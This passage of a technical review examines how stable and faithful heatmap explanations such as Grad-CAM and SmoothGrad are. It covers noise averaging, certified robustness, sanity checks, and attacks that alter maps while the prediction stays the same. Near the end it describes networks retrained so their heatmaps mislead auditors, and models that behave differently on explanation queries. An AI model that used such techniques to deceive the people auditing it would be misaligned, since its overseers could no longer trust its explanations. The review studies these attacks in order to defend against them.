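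| Images | Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Rank of Smooth Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | VGG-16 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.482 | 8th |
| Cartoons | ResNet-50 | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.299 | 10th |
| Traffic lights | VGG-16 | 0.380 | 0.338 | 0.326 | 13th |
| Traffic lights | ResNet-50 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.308 | 11th |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 5th |
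| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.649 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 4th |

Smooth Grad-CAM++ scored lower than Grad-CAM++ in five of the six rows. The differences were at most 0.01 on ResNet-50 and up to 0.04 on VGG-16. The ranks depend heavily on the images. Coarse maps do badly on targets as small as a cartoon eye and well on whole animals or vehicles.

On the traffic signs, Smooth Grad-CAM++ scored 0.864 with VGG-16 and 0.837 with ResNet-50, close to Grad-CAM++ in both cases. Its rank on this dataset is unreliable because the printed scores of four methods are identical to those of four others. For example, Eigen-CAM has the same three scores as SmoothGrad, which looks like a copying error.

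The ImageNet results also need careful interpretation, because nobody knows whether a network uses the whole outlined object. It might recognise a frog by its legs alone, and a faithful map would then leave out most of the frog. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues trust their simpler datasets more for this reason.

Smoothing didn't help pixel-gradient maps in this comparison either. SmoothGrad matched the target region less well than the raw gradient in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset, excluding the doubtful traffic-sign scores. With ResNet-50 on the cartoons, smoothing lowered the score from 0.533 to 0.327. This agrees with the results of ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad-squared, which did far better than SmoothGrad in that benchmark.

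### Blurring a finished heatmap

Blurring a finished map smooths it with less computation. Ozer and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 to several kinds of map and checked how often the peak fell in or near the marked box. They used the heart scans and a set of chest X-rays with foreign objects such as clips and buttons.

| Map | Heart scans, plain | Heart scans, blurred | X-rays, plain | X-rays, blurred |
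|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.572 | 0.546 |
| Pixel value × gradient | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.162 | 0.670 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.319 | 0.256 | 0.640 |

Blurring lowered Grad-CAM's score by about 5% on both datasets but greatly improved the two more detailed kinds of map. (Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a map with one value per pixel.) In a speckled map, the peak can be a single extreme pixel, and blurring moves it to an area where many neighbouring pixels are bright. An enlarged Grad-CAM map already changes gradually from one pixel to the next, so a narrow blur has little to smooth.

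In an enlarged CAM-style map, each grid cell covers many pixels, so errors at neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. This limits how much a narrow blur can reduce the effect of input noise. A blur wide enough to average several cells would steady the map more, but it would also merge objects that the original grid could separate.

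## Perturbations chosen to change the map, and guarantees against them

A heatmap that barely changes under random noise can change a lot under a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size. Let v be the gradient of one map value with respect to the pixels, as in the earlier calculation of the map's variance. Randomly adding ε or −ε to each pixel value changes the map value by about ε|v|, because most of the effects cancel. Someone who knows v can choose the signs so that all the effects add up. If v has the same size at all 150,528 pixel values, the total effect is √150,528, or about 388, times as large as with random signs.

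The adversarial attacks in earlier sections aim to mislead the network. The same technique can leave the prediction alone and target the map.

### The first attacks on maps

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced such attacks. They search for a perturbation δ that makes the maps M(x) and M(x + δ) as different as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε or changing the predicted class. The paper describes three attacks, each with its own measure of the difference. One lowers the map's values at the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and a third raises the map's values in a region that the attacker picks.

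Each attack took 300 small steps and kept the most successful image for which the prediction had not changed. In a ReLU network the gradient changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth function during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

They attacked pixel gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. With ε = 8, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, random signs left less than 30% of the 1,000 brightest pixels in place on average, but the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. The attacks reduced the overlap much further and moved the bright area. In one photograph, it moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, though the network still labelled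 the truck correctly. The network's confidence in its predictions hardly changed. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

Small CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than ImageNet photographs, probably because they have only 3,072 pixel values. By the arithmetic above, choosing the signs therefore multiplies the effect by at most 55.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps can be correct, because the network may respond differently around the perturbed image. The fragility is then a property of the network, and a method that hid it would be less faithful.

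### Where the class score curves

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a target of their choice. For a target map T, they searched for an image x′ that minimises

|M(x′) − T|² + γ · |S(x′) − S(x)|²

where S is the list of all the network's outputs and γ sets how much it matters to keep them the same. They attacked six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, which were usually the maps of unrelated photographs. Every prediction stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

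Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score for "hen" form a surface in the space of possible images, much as places of equal height form a contour line around a hill. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who wants to keep the score moves along the surface, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

|n(x′) − n(x)| ≤ λ · d ≤ β · C · d

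where d is the distance travelled along the surface, λ is the sharpest curvature nearby and C depends on the network's weights. The result also requires that the gradient never gets too short, because a short gradient turns easily.

The β comes from softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A ReLU network has surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus with a large β is almost identical to ReLU, while a small β rounds off the creases. The hidden unit from earlier sections, which adds 2 to the gradient when it is on, shows the effect:

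| Function | Contribution at input 0.1 | Contribution at input −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a β of about 1. At that value the contribution hardly changes, which adds stability but reduces fidelity somewhat, because the contribution then gives little indication of whether the original unit is on.

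Averaging over noise rounds off the creases in a similar way. For this unit, softplus with a β of 8.7 gives contributions of 1.41 and 0.59, close to the 1.38 and 0.62 from averaging in the earlier example. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two kinds of smoothing agree exactly for a one-layer network if the noise has a bell-shaped distribution close to a Gaussian. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look alike, but the earlier bound on how fast a blurred gradient can change holds at any depth.

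In their tests, both kinds of smoothing largely restored the original maps after an attack on the unsmoothed method. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed methods were much less effective, but smoothing doesn't give complete protection. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed maps resist mainly additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. Combining these with non-additive attacks could still manipulate the maps.

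### Training the network to resist

Changing the network is another option. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* builds on the geometric account and shows that limiting how fast the model's gradient changes makes gradient-based maps robust.

Ordinary adversarial training, which protects the prediction, may do little to protect the map. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The top quarter of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% in the adversarially trained network and 57.3% in the one trained without it. Bansal and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training made gradients far steadier under random noise. The networks and images differed, but the contrast fits the argument that a map resistant to random noise need not resist a chosen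 change. When Levine and colleagues also trained against attacks on the map, the overlap rose above 80%.

### Attacks on CAM-style maps

Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM among the methods that Ghorbani and Dombrowski attacked, but neither Ghorbani nor Dombrowski tested a CAM-style map. The curvature explanation also applies only partly to CAM-style maps, because it concerns the gradient. In ResNet-50, the gradient of the class score at the last layer is constant, so an attacker can't change it.

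An attacker can still change the feature maps. Average pooling discards position, so moving activations from one cell to another leaves every class score the same. In the toy farmyard photograph, swapping the activations of the top left and bottom right cells moves the peak of the hen map to the opposite corner, but the scores stay at 2 for "hen" and 1.5 for "tractor". The last steps of the network therefore offer no protection against such a swap, and whether a small change in the pixels can produce one depends on the earlier layers.

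Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, used small changes to input images to steer a ResNet-50's CAM maps towards patches of random shape and position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting maps differed from their targets by an average of 0.04 per pixel, and from the original maps by 0.50. The attack also changed the prediction to a random class, which should have moved the maps somewhat, but the new class was unrelated to the chosen patch.

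Zhang and colleagues also succeeded with the reverse attack, changing the prediction while keeping the CAM map within 0.05 per pixel of the original, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack on the prediction. An attacker can therefore make a map look stable when it should change.

*SentiNet* (2018) reports that optimised noise could make Grad-CAM reproduce a chosen heatmap precisely. Noise confined to one part of the image affected the heatmap only near that part.

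*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that changes a related kind of map while preserving the prediction. The map shows how similar each image patch is to a fixed description, so, as in CAM, the attack changes the features but not the weights. On ImageNet, the most highlighted patches before and after the attack had an overlap score of 0.45 to 0.55, although no probability changed by more than 0.004. On Flickr30k, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so the effect depends heavily on the images.

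In VGG-16, Grad-CAM's channel weights depend on a gradient that can change abruptly. The curvature account applies to these weights, with activations in place of pixels, and averaging derivatives as Smooth Grad-CAM++ does should make them harder to manipulate. But the feature maps are still computed from the attacked image, so an attacker can still change the class activation map through them.

### A guaranteed overlap for the brightest pixels

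A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the map by more than a stated amount. A failed attack doesn't provide that proof, because a better search might find such a perturbation.

Levine and colleagues start from a general result about averages. Take any map with values between 0 and 1, and average it over unlimited noisy copies with noise scale σ. If the average at some pixel is u, then for every image within distance ρ it stays between

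Φ( Φ⁻¹(u) − ρ/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(u) + ρ/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, an average of 0.5 must stay between 0.42 and 0.58.

The result holds for any network and any method of producing the map, so it also covers averages of rescaled CAM heatmaps. Its usefulness depends on the noise scale. The script *cam.py* averages such heatmaps, but its default noise is only 0.7% of the pixel range. At that noise level and the same ρ, the limits are practically 0 and 1, so the result guarantees nothing.

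The general result also limits changes in ranking. One pixel's average may fall while another's rises, so pixel i is certain to stay at least as bright as pixel j if

Φ( Φ⁻¹(u_i) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ u_j

To guarantee that at least 60 of the 100 brightest pixels stay in the top 100, it is enough to check this condition for the pixels ranked 60th and 140th. If fewer than 60 stayed, at least 41 newcomers would enter the top 100, and at least one of them would come from rank 141 or below. That newcomer would have to overtake one of the original top 60, which the condition rules out.

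In practice the number of copies is limited, so the certificate must allow for sampling error. With 50 copies of a 224-by-224 photograph, the method can guarantee the order of two averages with 95% confidence only if they differ by at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, but they still got no useful guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad with each map scaled to a maximum of 1, probably because most of the values are small and close together.

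Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the largest values in each copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Each pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it ranks near the top, so consistently important pixels score close to 1 and others close to 0. This gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

A perturbation that small can change at most 58 of the 150,528 pixel values in an 8-bit image by one brightness step each.

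### A vote for every pixel

An overlap guarantee gives one number for the whole image and doesn't show which parts of the map are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any method that produces a map:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.15, and compute a map for each.
2. In every map, label the brightest K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
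3. For each pixel, count the votes for the two labels.
4. Test whether the winning label would get more than 75% of the votes if the number of copies were unlimited, allowing a 0.1% risk of error.
5. Certify the label if the pixel passes the test. Otherwise abstain, and colour the pixel grey.

The test requires 89 of the 100 votes to agree for a single pixel. The simplest correction to limit the risk of error across all 50,176 pixels together raises this to 96.

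The certified radius follows from the general result of Levine and colleagues. A vote share of 75% can't fall below 50% until the image has moved a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold. Raising σ to about 0.33 extends the radius to 0.22, but most methods then certify fewer pixels. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold from 75% to 95%, no method could certify any pixels. This was inevitable with 100 copies, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would still get a unanimous vote 0.6% of the time, which is more than the allowed risk.

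They tested twelve methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. Five of the methods were CAM-style: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM, which weights each activation by the positive part of its own derivative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, these five kept more certified pixels as the radius grew than most methods that trace the score back through the network, and Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM had the most of the five. The CAM-style methods did poorly on a vision transformer.

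A second test joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of certified "important" pixels that fell in the correct quarter. CAM and Grad-CAM did best of the five methods. The other three scored below a random map as the radius grew. In ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM both discard channels with negative weights, so their maps depend less on the class. This could explain why they were more stable but more often highlighted the wrong photograph. Ablation-CAM should match Grad-CAM in this network, so its low score probably reflects a different formula or implementation.

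With K = 10%, CAM and Grad-CAM put almost all their certified "important" pixels in the correct quarter. Part of the improvement over K = 50% arises because, when a method certifies the brightest half of the grid, at most half of those pixels can fit in one quarter.

Anani and colleagues found that two other methods, LRP and RISE, had the best overall balance. LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, and RISE measures how random masks affect the score. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation because each map uses 6,000 masked images, so 100 copies need 600,000 passes through the network.

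### What a certificate covers

The certificate covers only the majority vote over noisy copies, not an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the same photograph or the exact brightness of any pixel. Smooth Grad-CAM++ in its original form isn't covered either, because it averages derivatives instead of finished maps.

The proof guarantees only that a certified label keeps its majority throughout the radius, which is weaker than Anani and colleagues' statement that the label stays the same. If the label's vote share fell from 80% to 60%, for example, a second run on the changed image would abstain at that pixel, even though the label would still have a majority.

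The radius of 0.10 is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness step in at most 650 of an 8-bit image's 150,528 values. The weakest Gaussian noise that Sarkar and colleagues tested changes a photograph by a distance about 87 times this radius. The certificates therefore can't show whether averaged maps stay steady as input variance grows.

The guarantees also do not show that a map is faithful. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the raw gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, had the most certified pixels of any method. But they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image and identified the correct quarter no more often than chance.

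## What a stable map does not show

A heatmap can stay stable because it reflects something the network consistently relies on, or because it hardly depends on the network at all. Changing the network's weights can sometimes distinguish these cases, but adding noise to the image cannot.

### Maps that ignore the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, working back from the output layer to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. A map that barely changes under this parameter randomisation test can't help anyone debug the network, because it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

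Randomizing the weights of Inception v3 changed the pixel-gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not the guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM maps, however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values became scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed maps soon fell to zero.

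Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

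The maps that failed looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an even patch of sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, while at an edge their states differ and the gradient changes. Random weights are therefore enough to outline a bird, and a viewer who already knows the picture shows a bird may mistake the outline for an explanation.

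Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Broad blobs tend to score well on SSIM even when their peaks move, as Ye and Farnia's comparison of retrained networks suggested. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the metrics and the visual impression disagreed for some methods in these tests.

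Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++ or its smoothed version. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ should change less than Grad-CAM when the final layer is randomized, because it drops the channels with negative weights, and a positively weighted sum of the rest looks similar for almost any random weights. The Grad-CAM++ maps in the leaf study changed a great deal in such a test, but that network was a transformer, whose activations can be negative.

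### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can fail the test even if its output depends on the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which integrated gradients passed once the comparison kept the signs of the values. It also cites *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) for the argument that some methods fail because of the choice of task.

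Binder and colleagues object that noise can score well on the test of sensitivity to a model's weights. Two unrelated images of random noise, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, have an SSIM of 0.15 under the formula in *COSE*, so a method that produced new noise every time would appear highly sensitive to the weights. They suspect that this improves the scores of pixel gradients, which resemble noise in ReLU networks.

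They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. When they randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, because a skip connection carries activations past that layer unchanged. Strong activations also tend to dominate in any random layers that follow. For example, two groups with the same number of activations might feed a unit with random weights, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches it in at most about 3% of random draws.

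Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that covers the highest-ranked parts of an image with blurred patches and measures how far the prediction score falls. Guided backpropagation did better than the pixel gradient on the blurring test but worse on the randomisation test. The researchers conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

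The test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it and its later revisions as measures of fidelity, or faithfulness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. Its example is SmoothGrad, which passes even though its map of a randomised network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector.

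### Highlights in places the network did not use

A map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong place. Draelos and Carin trace this fault in Grad-CAM to the way it averages derivatives over positions, which also makes its channel weights somewhat less sensitive to noise.

An example network has one channel and a grid of two positions. Its last layer has a separate weight for each position, with no average pooling. The weight for "hen" is 2 on the left and 0 on the right.

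| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 |
| Derivative of the hen score | 2 | 0 |
| HiResCAM: activation × own derivative | 6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average derivative | 3 | 4 |

The hen score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6, and all of it comes from the left. HiResCAM shows this correctly. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average derivative, which is 1, so its map peaks on the right, where the activation does not affect the score.

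Smoothing can't correct this map. The derivatives are 2 and 0 for every image, so averaging them over noisy copies changes nothing. Averaging the heatmaps themselves would only reduce the variation around 3 and 4. Grad-CAM++ also gives each channel a single weight, so its map has the same peak with or without smoothing.

Draelos and Carin trained two networks without average pooling. In these networks, the average straight-line distance between the Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. Their paper also shows chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

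Yet Grad-CAM matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average intersection over union was 31.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject such scores as a test of correctness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, which lie outside the train's outline.

The objection doesn't apply to the last layer of ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. In VGG-16, neither method is guaranteed to be exact. Even where HiResCAM is exact, it identifies only grid cells, and each cell responds to a large part of the photograph.

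### Networks with a known answer

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built networks in which some image regions could not affect a given score. They joined four photographs into a 2-by-2 grid but passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifying layer. The score for the top left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three. They placed another photograph of the same class as the top left one in the bottom right corner to see whether an attribution method would highlight it too.

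Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all highlighted both dogs. As in the two-position example, this happens because each channel has one weight for the whole grid, so a channel that responds to dogs highlights both. Layer-CAM weights each position separately and highlighted only the dog that affected the output. Pixel gradients also did almost perfectly, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.

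That success doesn't make pixel gradients better explanations in general. In ordinary networks that process the whole grid, Rao and colleagues found that pixel gradients were almost as likely to highlight the wrong photograph as the right one. The construction is also artificial, because an ordinary ResNet-18 pools over the whole grid. Both dogs would then raise the score, and a map that highlights both would be correct. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can detect highlights on regions that can't affect the score, but can't check the details within the right photograph.

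Rao and colleagues question Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over other methods. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. When they applied integrated gradients at the same late layer, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did.

### A shift that the network cancels

Maps can also change when nothing about the network's behaviour has. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and corrected for it in the first layer. If a first-layer unit computes wᵀx + b, its new constant is b − wᵀm, and

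wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

Everything after this step is identical. In the experiment with handwritten digits, one network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The two networks had the same weights and the same accuracy of 98.3%.

The raw gradient passed, but multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues made a chequered pattern appear in the maps for both baselines by adding a picture of that pattern instead of a constant. SmoothGrad behaved like whatever method it averaged, so smoothing didn't fix a method that failed.

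One could defend these methods by arguing that they measure contributions relative to a reference image, and that a reference of zero means something different after the shift. Users would then need to choose the reference deliberately rather than accept a default.

Kindermans and colleagues didn't test CAM-style maps, but the results for most of them follow from the equation. The two networks have the same feature maps and the same derivatives with respect to them, so CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce the same map for both. Smooth Grad-CAM++ does too if both runs use the same noise. In a convolutional network, this holds only if the padding around the image shifts by the same amount as the pixels. Score-CAM's map could change, because the method masks the image by multiplying pixel values towards zero, and zero is a different colour after the shift.

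### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

People often take a bright region to mean that changing it would change the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't support this inference. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's importance value depends only on its own function.

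A model with one pixel shows the problem. Let the pixel value be 0.5 and the baseline be black, and compare these two scores:

- f₁(x) = 2x
- f₂(x) = 6x up to x = 0.25, and 2 − 2x from there on

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's value, so completeness requires an importance value of 1 for both. But brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises f₁ by 0.2 and lowers f₂ by 0.2, so you can't tell from the importance value which way the score will move.

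The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near the image. If the class of possible models is rich enough, some pair of models behaves in these two ways and receives the same importance value. For any rule that uses this value to decide between the behaviours,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over models. A coin flip does equally well. The result applies to questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the model responds to a watermark at all. It doesn't apply to linear models, and ordinary training might avoid the worst cases.

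The theorem does not cover CAM-style maps. Grad-CAM's ReLU and rescaling make it incomplete. The original CAM splits the class score exactly, but among grid cells instead of pixels, and the part of the network it explains is linear. Being outside the theorem doesn't show that a CAM-style map can predict the effect of changing the photograph, because the layers below the grid are far from linear.

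The pixel gradient is exempt too, and for sufficiently small changes it correctly shows whether a model responds to a feature. To test larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues varied single features by up to 10% of their range in networks trained on eight datasets. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The SmoothGrad result may partly reflect the noise setting. If the study's notation gives the variance, σ was about 0.32, well above the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The study didn't test a CAM-style map.

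They suggest changing the feature and running the model again instead. If the score can't change faster than the feature, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to decide whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. For the farmyard photograph, just covering the comb and checking the new hen score would test the most obvious reading of the heatmap.

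*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) limits stability more directly, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The argument starts from equally accurate models that rank such features differently. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so the theorem concerns instability under retraining, not under image noise.

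### Networks trained to mislead

Someone who controls the network can choose what its heatmaps show. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with an extra penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ · (distance between the map and a chosen target)

One penalty used in retraining pushed the maps toward a bright frame around the edge of every picture. Another swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both. The maps changed across the whole ImageNet validation set, while accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, or 1 point if any of the network's five best guesses counts as correct. Retraining a network to make one explanation method misleading often made others misleading too.

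Heo and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests. A stability test could also miss this manipulation, since a map that always highlights the frame would hardly change under noise. The result is surprising for ResNet-50, where the map divides the class score exactly among the grid cells. Retraining probably moved evidence about the elephant into border cells, which can respond to pixels far from the border. The map would then still show correctly how much each cell contributes to the score, but the evidence in those cells would not come from the pixels beneath them.

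Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed both weights and architecture to produce any Grad-CAM map they wanted, with accuracy essentially unchanged. They also built a network whose maps are correct unless a particular pattern appears in the image. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes a target map that is harder to spot. It has 28 of its 49 cells bright around the edge, which makes it about as spread out as the maps of some ordinary networks. The paper attributes part of the weakness to explaining a single class score and proposes a map based on the full decision.

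Averaging may create another way for a map to mislead. Sarpong and Commey summarise work on models that discriminate on real data but appear fair in LIME and SHAP explanations. This is possible because both methods query the model with artificial inputs, which the model can detect and treat differently. The noisy copies of an image used in SmoothGrad are artificial inputs too. A network could in principle behave differently on clean and noisy images, and the averaged map would then describe only its behaviour on the noisy ones.

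All these attacks require a developer who wants to deceive. They matter more when an outside auditor relies on the heatmap as evidence than when engineers inspect a network they trained themselves.

### What people read into a heatmap

Viewers may prefer the less faithful map. In a crowd study by Draelos and Carin, workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight more focused on the named object for most classes. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM, although HiResCAM gave the exact contributions. Workers were asked how well each highlight fitted the object, so the study measures visual appeal, not whether they understood what the network had used.

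*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse when a heatmap looks convincing. A map has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and "causability" if the map helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding. A map can have either property without the other. For example, if a classifier relies on the edge of the slide, a map that highlights the edge may be causally valid but doesn't help the pathologist understand the disease.

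Experts disagree about how much explainability matters. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts on AI-based cancer tests considered accuracy and performance on new data essential, but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves regard explanations as an important source of trust, especially for high-risk decisions. Eshghi and colleagues call a heatmap a compact view of where a model looked, not a complete explanation. They add that studies still measure faithfulness, robustness and human trust with different protocols, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

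### Instability that smoothing hides

Smoothing can also hide erratic behavior by the network near an image. Suppose that over many noisy copies of the farmyard photograph, the hen score exceeds the tractor score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap follows a Gaussian distribution, the network predicts "tractor" for about 31% of the copies. An average of 50 hen maps may still show one clean patch over the hen, with no sign that the prediction changes between copies.

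A program that averages maps over noisy copies could also report the share of copies that changed the prediction, and show each cell's standard deviation beside its average. Neither would need another pass through the network. In the earlier one-pixel example, only the variance showed how widely the slope varies.

Hiding these swings is not always a fault, because the raw gradient and the average answer different questions. The score in that example was x + 0.01 sin(400x). Starting from x = 0, each slope predicts the effect of brightening the pixel as follows:

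| Increase in pixel value | Actual change in score | Predicted by raw slope (5) | Predicted by exact average (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0049 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For a change of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, the raw slope is almost exactly right, while the local average is wrong by a factor of five. For a change of 0.1, the average is close and the raw slope is wrong by a factor of almost five. Someone asking which broad parts of a picture the network relies on is interested in the larger changes, so a local average may be the right thing to compute. An engineer investigating why a particular image fooled the network also needs the raw behaviour.

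Averaging over neighbouring pixels can also bring out broad patterns. Rao and colleagues blurred finished integrated-gradients maps on VGG-11. With a wide blur, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did, but some of the highlight spread across the borders between photographs.

The defence of averaging holds only if the noise resembles the changes the user cares about. A network's response to Gaussian noise is weak evidence of how it would respond if the hen turned its head or the tractor drove away.
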